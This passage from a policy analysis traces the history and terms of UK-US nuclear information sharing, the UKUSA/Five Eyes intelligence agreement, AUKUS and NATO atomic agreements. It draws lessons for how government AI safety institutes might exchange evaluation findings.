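The expiry date had also brought the agreement back to Parliament at intervals. In the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), Joe Pitt-Rashid, a Ministry of Defence official, first described many of the changes to members of the House of Lords as "housekeeping". He withdrew the word when the members objected that Parliament was losing its regular review, and conceded that keeping the review would not have been a great disadvantage. The committee wanted the government to report to Parliament instead, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Lords urge AUKUS expansion to Canada, Japan, South Korea*.

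Seven members of the House of Commons argued that extending the agreement would violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. The government answers in the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* that the agreement does not provide for the transfer of nuclear weapons or of control over them, and is consistent with the treaty.

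Several of the less noticed changes concern information:

- Article II now expressly covers sensitive material below the level of secrecy, including "Controlled Unclassified Information" and technical data under export control. The recipient must protect such material at least as well as the supplier does.
- The supplier must also put each release through its own internal procedures, on top of the tests in the agreement.
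- Before either side publishes anything that draws on shared information, both governments must review it.
- If the two sides ever end the whole agreement, the main rules on secrecy, use and third parties will continue to protect what they have already exchanged. The 1958 text had no such provision.

The first of these changes matters for unclassified AI evaluation material because it shows that two governments can protect sensitive information under a binding agreement without first classifying it.

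The amendment also made naval propulsion exchanges reciprocal, so Britain can now supply reactor technology to the United States. It replaced the British indemnity for submarine plants with a rule that the recipient gives up its claims against the supplier, except claims under a contract.

### What the text leaves out

No article gives either government a right to inspect the other. Britain, for example, cannot use the agreement to send officials into an American laboratory to check how British secrets are stored. Even for nuclear material, which can be counted and weighed, each side only "guarantees" that its controls are adequate, and the two consult about methods when both wish to. Under the public text, a government can learn how well its ally protects a secret only from what the ally tells it or from a leak, although the classified annex or the separate security arrangements that Article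 VI relies on may provide for visits.

Neither government can take a dispute to a court or an arbitrator. The 1958 text had no procedure for disputes, and the 2024 amendment requires the two governments to settle disagreements "through mutual consultations without recourse to any dispute settlement mechanisms". In any case, a tribunal would have had to see the secrets to judge a dispute. A government that believes its ally is withholding too much can complain, hold back its own information, or give notice under Article II.

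The agreement creates no general duty to disclose weapon designs. Under part B of Article II, the supplier must share information only once it has itself decided that the recipient needs it. Suppose American scientists discovered that an explosive used in both countries' warheads became unstable with age. No clause plainly obliges them to warn the British. They would first have to conclude that the warning was necessary to improve British weapons, or agree with Britain that it was necessary for one of the purposes in part A, and Britain could hardly ask about a danger it had not heard of. The agreement also sets no time limit for deciding what to share, so a government could comply with every article and still deliver its warning years late.

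## The 1958 agreement in use: joint working groups, results and the extension to Australia

The 1958 agreement set no timetable for sharing information, but American and British weapon designers met within four weeks of its taking effect on 4 August. The American side needed the president's approval for what it would disclose. On 19 August the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission sent Eisenhower a list of what they proposed to tell the British, and he approved it two days later. Vance (1958), the commission's acting chairman, confirmed afterwards in *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower* that the American delegation had kept to the list.

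### The first meetings

The two sides met in Washington in the last week of August. Vance gives the dates as 27 to 29 August, but the Atomic Energy Commission's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1958) gives 25 to 27 August. Vance's dates are more likely, because he enclosed a joint report that leading members of both delegations had signed on the 29th. The heads of the weapons laboratories attended. William Penney and William Cook represented Aldermaston, the British weapons establishment, and Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos and Edward Teller of Livermore joined officials on the American side.

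The Americans handed over a written report and then spoke in more detail about nine weapons that were in production or soon would be. They gave each weapon's size, weight, shape and yield, which the 1955 agreement had already allowed, as well as its mechanical and electrical design and the amount of nuclear material inside. The British gave the same kinds of facts about their own weapons. After finishing the agenda, the British also described the general state of their programme, two small fission devices (one not yet tested) and the weapons they hoped to develop, the kind of openness that Part B of the agreement rewarded.

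The second meeting took place in Albuquerque from 15 to 17 September, and the commission planned to get a new determination from Eisenhower for it. This time the Americans brought blueprints, material specifications and experimental data for five warheads, along with information on two weapons in development. The British gave similar information on a fission bomb in their stockpile, a 2,200-pound thermonuclear bomb and several smaller or planned designs.

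The Atomic Energy Commission and Macmillan both thought Britain had something to trade. In its report to Congress, the commission judged that British knowledge of two-stage thermonuclear devices matched American knowledge of about 1954 or 1955, which put Britain three or four years behind in the main technology. In another area, which censors have removed from the released text, it judged the British to be level with the American position of 1956 or slightly ahead of it. The commission did not want to copy any British weapon whole, but at least one British technique was new to American designers and interested them a great deal. Macmillan rated Britain more highly, writing in his diary that the Americans had expected to do all the giving and had found Britain as far advanced as themselves in some respects, or further.

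The meetings also exposed gaps that the British may not have known about. After the Washington talks, the Atomic Energy Commission noted that the British had apparently made no major effort to ensure their weapons were "one-point safe", meaning that accidentally setting off the explosive at a single point would not cause a nuclear explosion. No clause clearly required the Americans to warn them, but specialists who compared designs could see the problem for themselves. By the following summer, "safety philosophy" was one of the subjects of visits between the two programmes.

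The exchange soon also covered tests and intelligence. Two scientists from Los Alamos watched a large British test at Christmas Island in September and received details of the instruments used to measure it. The Americans then invited British observers to tests in October, and a third meeting that month dealt with test instruments. The Defense Department and the CIA sponsored a fourth meeting, on Soviet nuclear weapons, just before talks with the Soviets opened in Geneva on 31 October. In about ten weeks the two governments moved from describing their weapons to sharing blueprints and then intelligence, which gave each side a chance to judge the other's competence before it handed over anything as revealing as a blueprint.

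### One American design in British service

The clearest result of these meetings was a British hydrogen bomb based on an American design, the Mark 28. The Americans described the design in Washington and handed over the blueprints in Albuquerque. The Mark 28 was one of their newest weapons. A 2,000-pound version had entered production for the American stockpile only that quarter, and production was behind schedule.

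Britain had a thermonuclear bomb of about the same weight as the Mark 28. It probably chose the American bomb mainly because it was already in production and because nuclear testing was being suspended. Eisenhower had announced the American suspension on 22 August, and Britain joined it that autumn, which made it risky to rely on a new British design that might need more tests.

Because the 1958 agreement forbade the transfer of complete weapons, the British had to make the bomb themselves. The Atomic Energy Commission recorded visits to American facilities in the summer of 1959 to discuss "Mk-28 production problems", probably including those of making it in Britain. In the same quarter Eisenhower approved telling the British the prices of the weapon components that the 1959 amendment had just allowed them to buy. The British version, called Red Snow, went into the Royal Air Force's Yellow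 Sun bombs and Blue Steel missiles in the early 1960s.

If that reading of the visits is right, even an experienced laboratory needed more than blueprints to reproduce another laboratory's work. An AI testing institute could have the same difficulty reproducing an elicitation method from a written description.

### The Joint Working Groups

By mid-1959 the two governments had divided the exchange among 15 Joint Working Groups, each responsible for one technical subject. Either the Atomic Energy Commission or Aldermaston chaired 13 of them, and the US Defense Department chaired the other two. Those 13 had all met by the end of September.

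The groups reported and made recommendations to a periodic review meeting of the two countries, which looked at the whole programme and considered further areas for cooperation. The first meeting took place in England in April 1959, and officials planned the second for Washington in October. Before American scientists could discuss a new subject, the president had to make the risk determination that Article I requires. Eisenhower made six of these determinations in the third quarter of 1959. One allowed the two sides to explore concepts for a warhead of 500 to 600 pounds, and another covered ways of testing underground and in outer space.

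The approvals therefore applied to subjects, and the scientists could talk freely within them. Many technical decisions still went to the president until 30 September 1959, when he delegated them to the commission and the Defense Department, acting jointly. This gave American officials a standing procedure, thirteen months after the president had approved the contents of a single meeting.

Parliamentary answers show how the system had grown by the end of the century. In Hansard's *Joint Working Groups*, a defence minister listed 16 groups. Their subjects included warhead physics, energetic materials (mainly explosives), computer codes, manufacturing, counter-terrorism technology and the response to warhead accidents. Their numbers ran from 6 to 43, so if officials numbered the groups in sequence, at least 27 others had closed by then. The minister also gave the number of meetings connected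 with them:

| | In the UK | In the US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 (from May) | 64 | 79 | 143 |
| 1998 | 78 | 148 | 226 |
| 1999 | 78 | 123 | 201 |
| 2000 | 66 | 116 | 182 |
| 2001 | 61 | 120 | 181 |

There were 933 meetings under the 1958 agreement in less than five years, 63% of them in the United States. In 2001 the joint working groups averaged about 11 meetings each. Three American laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) sent people to the warhead physics group's meeting at Aldermaston in October 2000.

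The list of subjects changed with the work. A minister's answer in Hansard from the mid-1990s includes "test monitoring", but the 16 later groups do not, and by then neither country was testing. Hansard (2003) adds neutron sources and the compatibility of materials to the subjects covered since 1973. Counter-terrorism had a working group by the mid-1990s, long before the agreement mentioned such work. The 2024 amendment, in the text from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, states "for the avoidance of doubt" that the agreement's purposes include support for reducing nuclear threats. Officials had apparently read the old wording broadly for decades before the amendment confirmed that reading.

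The two countries also exchange some information outside the joint working groups, through separate visits and reports. Hansard (2004) lists the headings for one year of these exchanges, which include radiochemistry, intelligence, arms control technology and methods for assessing safety. Headings and meeting counts show that the countries were in frequent contact, but not how often one side taught the other something important or refused to.

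### What each side gained and what Britain gave up

Historians depend heavily on participants for evidence of that kind. Jenifer Mackby and Paul Cornish edited the main collection of their accounts in 2008, for a think tank in each country. According to CSIS's *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years*, the volume contains abstracts of 36 oral histories, and the interviewees include former defence secretaries, laboratory directors and admirals. The editors asked contributors to recount how the relationship "flourished" despite obstacles such as Suez. People who had spent their careers on the exchange were likely to answer favourably, so the collection is better evidence of how the system worked than of whether it was worthwhile.

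Both countries gained materials as well as knowledge. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium. Joe Pitt-Rashid, the Ministry of Defence official who gave evidence to the International Agreements Committee in 2024, valued having separate groups of scientists who could take a fresh look at each other's problems. So few people have clearance for this work that neither country can easily find a second opinion at home. An opinion piece in Defense One (2026) argues that Washington has also gained a close defence relationship that extends well beyond Europe.

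Britain has gained more than the United States overall. Pitt-Rashid told the committee that the agreement had saved Britain a lot of money, though he couldn't say how much. He at first resisted the suggestion that the exchange was one-way. He then accepted that more materials and goods came into Britain than left it and that, on balance, the United States subsidised the British programme.

The drawback for Britain has been dependence on the United States, which went beyond one warhead design. Britain carried out 24 nuclear tests at the American site in Nevada between 1962 and 1991, and when the United States stopped testing in 1992, Britain had no other site ready. Since the 1960s it has also bought its submarine-launched missiles from the United States, under separate sales agreements. Lord Howell, a committee member, asked whether other countries might conclude that Britain could not have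 a nuclear force without American parts. Pitt-Rashid replied that the prime minister alone controls the weapons and that the force would probably be more expensive without American help. The prime minister's control over the weapons' use does not settle how long Britain could maintain them if that help stopped.

The amount of help has never been guaranteed either. NonPro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) uses historical evidence, including a memo written for a British defence secretary, to argue that cooperation has fluctuated since 1958. The agreement allows for this because it leaves so much to the supplier's judgement.

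Parliament has had little chance to weigh these costs. *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (Butler, 2004) reports that the government had declined to make time for a debate on that year's extension and had refused to give campaigners an official copy of the agreement as amended. Butler therefore published an unofficial version assembled from American sources. Twenty years later the Lords committee questioned officials in public, but with limited success. Lord Etherton asked whether new wording on submarine technology, which allows transfers to "persons designated by the recipient party", would extend to third parties. Pitt-Rashid did not know, nor did he know whether Congress would keep a power of review that Parliament was losing. He offered to write to the committee on both points.

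Some secrecy about warheads is unavoidable, but none of these questions required the officials to reveal a design. A government can publish the rules of an exchange and an estimate of its value without publishing the information exchanged.

### Does the exchange break the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The most serious legal objection comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both countries signed in 1968. States with nuclear weapons promise in Article I not to transfer them to anyone and not to help states without such weapons to make them. All parties promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race.

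In July 2004, campaigners obtained a legal opinion from Rabinder Singh, a barrister, and Christine Chinkin, a professor of international law. It concluded that there was a strong case that renewing the 1958 agreement would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Singh and Chinkin relied mainly on the treaty's sixth article, which requires a good-faith effort towards nuclear disarmament. They argued that this was hard to reconcile with extending an agreement that exists partly to improve each country's ability to design and make nuclear weapons, because doing so meant the two governments were planning to maintain and improve their arsenals for years.

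Pitt-Rashid told the Lords committee on behalf of the British government that the 1958 agreement came before the treaty and that the two had always been consistent. The agreement forbids the transfer of weapons, as the treaty does, and Britain remains committed to negotiating in good faith. The American government also maintains that the cooperation is lawful.

The governments have the stronger argument on Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States supplies Britain with parts, materials and designs, but not complete weapons. The article's ban on helping other states make weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear states, and Britain already counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

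Their reply on the sixth article is weaker. The date of the original agreement doesn't help them much, because the two governments have extended it repeatedly since the treaty took effect. When Lord German asked what Britain had done for disarmament in the previous ten years, Pitt-Rashid described the worsening behaviour of other states and offered to send details in writing. But the article requires negotiation and sets no date for disarmament, so a government can claim to comply while it maintains its weapons. No court has ruled on whether the 1958 agreement violates the treaty, and the exchange has continued throughout the dispute.

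### Opening the submarine secrets to Australia

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a security partnership whose first aim was to provide Australia with conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. A second part covers other technologies, including AI. Britain had bought its first submarine reactor from the United States under the 1958 agreement and had continued to use American technology, so the third-party rule applied to much of what it knew about submarine reactors, and it could not share this freely with Australia.

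Under that rule, American consent alone had not been enough since 1959, so the United States first had to make it lawful to share the information with Australia directly. Its Atomic Energy Act made this possible because the "substantial progress" test applies to weapon designs but not to information on military reactors. Under the act, sharing reactor information must still contribute to mutual defence, and the president must still find the risk acceptable.

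The three governments signed an agreement on exchanging naval nuclear propulsion information on 22 November 2021. President Biden made the required determination and sent the text to Congress, and the agreement took effect on 8 February 2022. American and British officials could then tell Australians what running a naval reactor involved, including classified details, to help Australia decide what kind of submarine it wanted and whether it could look after one safely. The agreement covered only information and did not allow either country to send Australia a reactor.

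A second agreement, signed on 5 August 2024, replaced the first when it took effect on 17 January 2025. It continues the exchange of information and adds the transfer of equipment and nuclear material. Commodore Paul Carter, who helped run the programme at the Ministry of Defence, told the International Agreements Committee that the United States would sell Australia three complete submarines and Rolls-Royce would build reactors for the submarines Australia builds itself. Each reactor would arrive as a finished power module, so the Australians would have no access to the fuel inside. They would still need to know how to operate the reactor and dispose of it safely, and could call on American and British experts for help.

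| | 2021 agreement | 2024 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Information on naval reactors | Yes | Yes |
| Reactors and other equipment | No | Yes |
| Nuclear fuel | No | Yes, sealed inside power units |
| Nuclear weapon designs | No | No |

Australia accepted heavier obligations than Britain has under the current 1958 agreement. It must indemnify its two suppliers against nuclear risks connected with what they provide, much as Britain had to for its first submarine plant. The three-way agreement runs until the end of 2075, but any of the governments can leave on a year's notice.

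As a state without nuclear weapons, Australia also has to satisfy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that none of the fuel will end up in a bomb. In October 2024 officials told the Lords committee that Australia would need its own agreement with the agency and that talks with it were under way. The sealed units help because they make it harder to remove fuel unnoticed.

The 1958 agreement remained a separate treaty, and Australia did not join it. Carter said that AUKUS submarines would have been impossible without it, because the design combines American and British technology. The three governments made a new agreement that gave Australia access to one subject from the older exchange, but not to warhead design.

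Nearly five months passed between the AUKUS announcement and the first lawful exchange of reactor secrets with Australia, although all three leaders wanted the exchange. The delay hardly mattered for submarines that would take decades to build, but AI findings can go out of date within months. A government that waited for a dangerous finding before negotiating an agreement to share it could easily deliver its warning too late.

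## The UKUSA agreement and the Five Eyes alliance

The UKUSA agreement avoids much of the delay of case-by-case decisions, because British and American codebreakers settled the terms of exchange before they knew what they would find. Each side routinely passes on what it collects and needs a reason to hold anything back. Under the 1958 agreement, by contrast, a government shares a weapon design only after deciding that its ally needs it. The British and American AI institutes reportedly based their 2024 testing agreement on the UKUSA relationship between GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the American National Security Agency (NSA).

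The United States and Britain signed the UKUSA agreement on 5 March 1946 to continue their wartime codebreaking partnership. Two boards of intelligence officials signed for them, and neither Congress nor Parliament voted on the text. The agreement stayed secret until June 2010, when GCHQ and the NSA released papers covering 1940 to 1956 (NSA, *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available*, 2010).

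The released papers include two drafts of the agreement. Both sides approved the first, NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), four months before signing. The second is a redraft of October 1956, which is in the NSA's file on the 1955 revision. Officials had agreed to it informally, but the boards had not yet adopted it. The two drafts have almost identical rules on what to share.

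### What each side must share, and how it can refuse

The agreement covers six kinds of product from work on foreign communications:

- "traffic", meaning intercepted messages as they were collected
- documents and equipment obtained from foreign communications services
- traffic analysis, which works out who is contacting whom, and how often, even when nobody can read the messages
- cryptanalysis, the work of breaking codes
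- decrypted and translated messages
- information on how a foreign state organises its communications, including its procedures and equipment

The National Archives' *Highlights Guide* lists some of the finished reports that GCHQ produced in the late 1940s. One records a radio-telephone call between two senior Soviet officers about a secret decree appointing an aviation chief for the interior ministry. An American analyst with only that report would have had to trust the British translation, but one who also had the intercept could have checked it or noticed something the British had missed.

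An appendix to the 1956 redraft requires each side to supply all this material "continuously, currently, and without request". Each side must also tell the other about its activities, priorities and facilities, including planned ones. A recipient can therefore receive material it didn't know existed.

One side can exclude a product from the exchange only if the other agrees. If GCHQ wanted to withhold one foreign embassy's messages, for example, it would have to ask the Americans for an exception, which would reveal that it was reading those messages. Both sides also promised to keep exceptions to "the absolute minimum" and to make none without first reporting and agreeing on them. Sir Edward Travis, the head of British codebreaking, had argued for this at a meeting in October 1945, telling American officials that any reservations should be known to both sides.

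A looser rule applies to methods and techniques. The default is still to share everything, but either side can withhold a method without the other's consent when its "special interests" require it. It must notify the other side and describe the method well enough to convey its significance, and it alone judges whether the description is good enough. For example, if GCHQ found a new way to break a cipher machine, it could withhold the technique, but it would have to tell the NSA that it had one and roughly why it mattered. It would still have to share the messages it read with that technique.

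The texts don't explain why the rule for methods is looser. The reason is probably that a single technique can decrypt thousands of messages but becomes useless once the target learns of it and changes the cipher.

| Material | Default | What a side must do to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Products, under UKUSA | Share everything | Get the other side's agreement |
| Methods, under UKUSA | Share everything | Notify the other side and describe what is missing |
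| Weapon designs, under the 1958 agreement | Share nothing until the supplier decides the ally needs it | Consult, then decide against sharing |

The rule on methods would suit elicitation methods well. CAISI could withhold a technique that made a model far more capable at hacking, but it would have to tell AISI that it had one. AISI would then know that its own lower score might understate the model's capability.

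The agreement provides no way to enforce either rule. A government that secretly withheld an intercept would break the agreement, but the other might never find out, and no court could hear a complaint. Either side can also end the agreement "at any time on notice", without waiting a year. The partnership has still lasted 80 years, so the weak exit terms have not prevented a stable exchange.

### Third parties, and how three more countries joined

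UKUSA's third-party rule is much wider than that of the 1958 agreement, which covers only information supplied by the other side. Under UKUSA, each side must, with limited exceptions, get the other's agreement before taking any action with a third party on communications intelligence, even if it uses only its own material. It must then share the results with the other side. Britain could not have started exchanging intercepts with France without asking Washington first. The 1945 draft also forbade either side to reveal the agreement's existence to any third party, but the 1956 redraft allowed disclosure if both agreed.

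Applied to AI, a rule this wide would require AISI to get American consent before testing a model jointly with Japan. That would be hard to reconcile with AISI's membership of the Network, whose members test models together.

The agreement defined third parties as everyone outside the United States and the British Commonwealth. Canada, Australia and New Zealand were not parties to the agreement, but as Commonwealth members they were not third parties either. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* calls them "Second Parties". According to the NSA, the agreement was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956.

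Taken literally, the definition would also have admitted India and Pakistan. A separate appendix prevented this by naming Canada, Australia and New Zealand as the only Commonwealth countries in the exchange and requiring Britain to get American views before approaching any other Commonwealth country.

Canada, Australia and New Zealand had to accept the common security regulations before they received anything, and they would lose British cooperation if they stopped following them. They also received less than the founders did, because Britain and the United States agreed to send them only the technical material that the director of GCHQ or the NSA judged relevant to their own tasks. Originator control still applied within the alliance, so neither founder could pass on the other's intelligence items without consent, except as the two agreed from time to time.

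The appendix gives the most detail on Australia and New Zealand, which worked through a centre in Melbourne with an integrated British, Australian and New Zealand staff. The NSA dealt directly with the centre on tasks the NSA had selected. Their exchanges were to be "complete in scope", but in special circumstances either could withhold material at its own discretion, whereas Britain and the United States needed each other's consent to withhold material.

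### What makes sharing by default practicable

A government can share secrets with another government without reviewing each one only if it trusts how the recipient will handle them. The 1945 draft called for "identical security regulations" in both countries, while the 1956 redraft called for jointly written principles as the basis for each country's own rules. Each country's board approved recipients at home, but both boards had to approve any third party. An American official could therefore predict how a British office would store an intercept and who could read it.

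The two countries used the same codewords for the same types of intelligence, so a reader in either capital knew which handling rules applied to a document. Either board could insist on a new codeword if it thought one was necessary. The name "Five Eyes" comes from a later marking, "AUS/CAN/NZ/UK/US Eyes Only", which limited a document to readers in those five countries.

The regulations also let a commander send the least sensitive category of intelligence uncoded if troops urgently needed it and had no secure link. Preferably, the message would be an order worded so that nobody could trace it to an intercept. Many AI warnings would also need to be worded as instructions that don't reveal their source. For example, a hospital could receive an instruction to fix a particular piece of software within two days without learning that an unreleased model had found the flaw.

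Each country also keeps a senior liaison officer in the other. Under the 1956 redraft, liaison officers normally had "unrestricted access" to the parts of the partner's agency that produced intelligence, except areas holding material that the partner did not exchange. The agencies could also place specialists in each other's units, and they encouraged short visits to work on particular problems. An officer who visits a codebreaking section every week is likely to notice if its reports stop arriving, so this access gives each side some check on the other. The public text of the 1958 agreement has no comparable provisions.

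The two boards also left technical matters to the directors of the NSA and GCHQ, who understood them. In May 1955 they let the directors change several appendices by mutual agreement, provided the changes stayed within the spirit of existing policy. The redraft made this division permanent. The boards set policy, and the directors made technical arrangements and recorded them in ordinary letters and signals. In the nuclear exchange, by contrast, Eisenhower was still approving subjects himself in 1959.

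Two smaller provisions protect private interests. Neither side may pass intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially, including a government body, unless the other side consents each time. A country that receives a device from its partner may have to pay royalties to the device's owner, even if the partner uses it free of charge. An AI agreement would need similar provisions to stop a developer's unreleased test results from reaching its competitors through an allied government.

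### When partners cut or narrowed the exchange

The longest interruption involved New Zealand. In February 1985 David Lange's Labour government refused a visit by the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. In response, the United States cancelled military exercises and cut off much of the intelligence it sent to New Zealand. In 1986 it suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the alliance that also includes Australia. Australia kept exchanging intelligence with New Zealand, but it could not pass on American material without American consent.

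The signals partnership survived the public break. The journalist Nicky Hager interviewed New Zealand intelligence staff for *Secret Power* (1996) and reported that much of the exchange with the allied agencies had continued. New Zealand expanded its contribution in 1989 by opening a satellite interception station at Waihopai. A leaked American diplomatic cable dated the full restoration of intelligence ties to August 2009, 24 years after the dispute began.

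The United States restricted the intelligence it shared with New Zealand to punish it for a decision about ships, although New Zealand had not leaked anything or broken a security rule. A partner that follows every rule of an exchange can therefore still lose part of it over an unrelated dispute. The United States narrowed the exchange instead of ending it, probably because ending it would also have meant losing New Zealand's intercepts.

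News organisations reported three restrictions in 2025, all limited to particular subjects. In March the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. The Financial Times reported that Washington had also told allies not to pass on American material, using originator control to limit what other countries could share with Kyiv.

In August CBS News reported that Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had ordered American agencies in a July memo to withhold intelligence on the peace negotiations between Russia and Ukraine from all foreign governments, including the other four members of the Five Eyes. According to the report, the memo did not appear to stop diplomats from sharing what they had learned through their own channels, or to affect military information for Ukraine. The other four governments had a strong interest in the talks and would have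 wanted the withheld intelligence.

In the third case, CNN reported in November that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. Britain had supplied it for years so that the US Coast Guard could stop the boats and arrest the crews. After American forces began attacking such boats that September, British officials concluded that the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit in them. CNN's sources were anonymous, and Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the story false. CNN described no wider break, and cooperation on other subjects apparently continued.

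UKUSA's text may not govern any of these three cases, because it applies to communications intelligence and the reports concerned intelligence more generally. But the cases suggest that partners who disagree stop sharing on the disputed subject and keep sharing on others, which is easier when information already moves in separate streams. An AI exchange would benefit from the same separation, so that a dispute over access to one company's models would not also stop warnings about biological risks.

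### Dependence, oversight and leaks

Critics argue that the alliance makes its smaller members dependent on the United States. In 2013 the Guardian reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, showed the American government had paid GCHQ at least £100 million over three years. In one of the documents, GCHQ worried about being seen to do its share. An agency that relies on a partner's money and intercepts may find it hard to refuse that partner's requests.

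The agreement was meant to limit such dependence from the start. An appendix dated January 1955 described giving one country sole responsibility for a major task as "undesirable and impracticable" as a main principle. The agencies would look for ways to reduce duplication, but both would still receive almost all the raw traffic, so each could keep its own experts and check the other's work. The NSA, the larger partner, benefited from this arrangement in January 2000, when its computers failed for about three days and GCHQ covered for it. Britain may depend on the NSA more than the NSA depends on Britain, but the dependence has always been mutual. This is less true of Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which have less to offer in return.

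The criticism of oversight is harder to answer. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) objects that the current agreement is secret. Privacy International sued for later papers but obtained only some appendices from 1956 to 1961. It also objects that governments have sometimes treated their own oversight bodies as third parties, so a parliamentary committee or inspector needs a foreign agency's permission to see what that agency supplied. Even ministers can know too little. Lange wrote in the foreword to Hager's book that, as prime minister, he had not understood how far his country was part of an integrated network.

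Defenders reply that national law still applies to shared material. The British parliamentary committee that oversees the agencies found in July 2013 that GCHQ had not evaded British law by obtaining messages through the American PRISM programme. However, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about the agencies, ruled in 2015 that the arrangements for receiving such material had been unlawful and became lawful only once the government disclosed some of the safeguards during the case. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in Britain's rules for receiving foreign intelligence.

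The courts therefore accepted the exchange once its rules were public enough. This supports the critics' case for publication, because the government had kept the rules secret until campaigners, including Privacy International, went to court.

Privacy International also accepts that the third-party rule can protect people. It cites Maher Arar, a Canadian whose name appeared in inaccurate Canadian intelligence that reached the United States. American officials detained him for 12 days and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. A supplier that keeps control over its information can try to prevent such misuse. The group proposes keeping that control but adding an exception to the agreement that lets oversight bodies in both countries see shared material. An AI exchange could adopt that exception with little added risk, because showing a result to a cleared inspector does not make it more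 available to an attacker.

The third criticism is that a leak in one country exposes the secrets of all five. Snowden took his material from the American system, but British officials said that files seized from a courier in 2013 included about 58,000 secret British documents. Indonesia recalled its ambassador to Australia and suspended some cooperation after the press used Snowden's papers to report that Australia had targeted the Indonesian president's phone. Smaller partners have also exposed larger ones, as when Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold allied intelligence to Russia for several years before his arrest in 2012.

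Some of the leaked papers raised doubts about how far the partners trusted each other. The Associated Press described the 1946 agreement as a secret deal in which the two countries would not spy on one another, but no article in the main text of the 1945 draft or the 1956 redraft forbids such spying. Both texts exclude the two countries' own communications from the definition of "foreign" communications, which means only that the agreement does not require the countries to exchange them. A 2005 draft NSA directive, leaked in 2013, describes policies under which either country could act alone against the other's citizens. Any restraint the partners show seems to rest on custom or on rules outside the main text.

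The case for sharing by default is weaker for the most dangerous AI findings than it was for intercepts. The usual reply to criticism about leaks is that sharing has been worth the losses, and the partners' decision to continue the exchange after both Snowden and Delisle supports this. But the partners were judging intelligence that often loses its value once a target changes its codes. A leaked method for making a weapon with an AI model could remain useful to attackers for as long as they had a model capable of following it, and the risk of such a leak grows as an exchange admits more people and countries.

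### The joint warning on frontier AI

The alliance has started to make joint public statements about AI. On 22 June 2026 the heads of its cyber security agencies warned that the most advanced AI models would transform attack and defence sooner than industry expected. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months," and urged leaders to act quickly. CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 to become widely available within the year, despite companies' efforts to restrict access.

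The signatories of *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, 2026) belong to the signals agencies or work closely with them. They included the NSA's cybersecurity director and the head of the New Zealand centre, which is part of that country's signals agency. The institutions that run the older intelligence exchange can therefore already agree on a forecast about AI and publish it together.

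It is less clear how much secret evidence the five agencies shared to reach this judgement. AISI's published results from April pointed to the same conclusion, so the agencies could have reached it without exchanging any findings. They may also have had unequal access to the newest models. According to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, American intelligence agencies had early access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the US government had blocked foreign nationals from using either model shortly before the statement.

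## Narrower agreements with other allies: NATO atomic information and general security agreements

Most American allies are outside the Five Eyes and have no agreement with the United States on weapon design, but it has shared secrets with them for decades. Its agreements with them on nuclear information used much the same terms as its agreement with Britain but covered fewer subjects. For other secrets, the United States and many other governments have signed general security agreements, which set rules for protecting whatever the parties share. Most members of the Network would probably have to start with an agreement this narrow. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) recommends that AI institutes exchange findings through existing frameworks for classified information.

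### The nuclear terms with fewer subjects

On 22 June 1955, a week after Britain signed its own agreement on atomic information, the fifteen members of NATO signed one in Paris. Under the text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* (1956), the United States would supply whatever it "deems necessary" for the same three purposes as in the British agreement (planning, training and assessing enemies), with the same bar on design information. The agreement took effect only after every member had formally accepted it, nine months later.

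NATO had to report to the United States from time to time on how it had used the information it received, listing the documents transferred and the people who held certain categories of the information. Nationals of a country that joined NATO later could not see the information until their government had accepted the agreement. The public text of the 1958 agreement does not require Britain to provide a similar list. An AI institute could use a list of readers to trace a leak, though the list would not show how carefully each reader stored the material.

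The United States signed an agreement with West Germany in Bonn on 5 May 1959, ten months after the British one. Much of the text published in the United Nations Treaty Series is identical to the British agreement, including the condition about contributing to a common defence and the test of "unreasonable risk". West Germany also accepted the stricter third-party rule that Britain's 1959 amendment introduced. Article II of the German agreement includes four of the five purposes in part A of the British Article II, omitting only military reactors, and the two governments decide jointly what each purpose requires. It has no equivalent of part B, which covers weapon design.

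West Germany could therefore learn how to carry and use American bombs, but not how to build them. The United States would also transfer some equipment for training, but only from the wider weapon system, such as fittings on the aircraft. From that July, Britain could buy non-nuclear parts of the bomb itself.

In 1964 NATO replaced its agreement with one that added a fourth purpose, the development of delivery systems, and the "unreasonable risk" test. Information could now go to member governments as well as to NATO's own staff, though only to people whose NATO work required it. A member needed American permission to pass it to another member. Recipients had to keep protecting the information even if the agreement ended, a safeguard the British agreement lacked until 2024.

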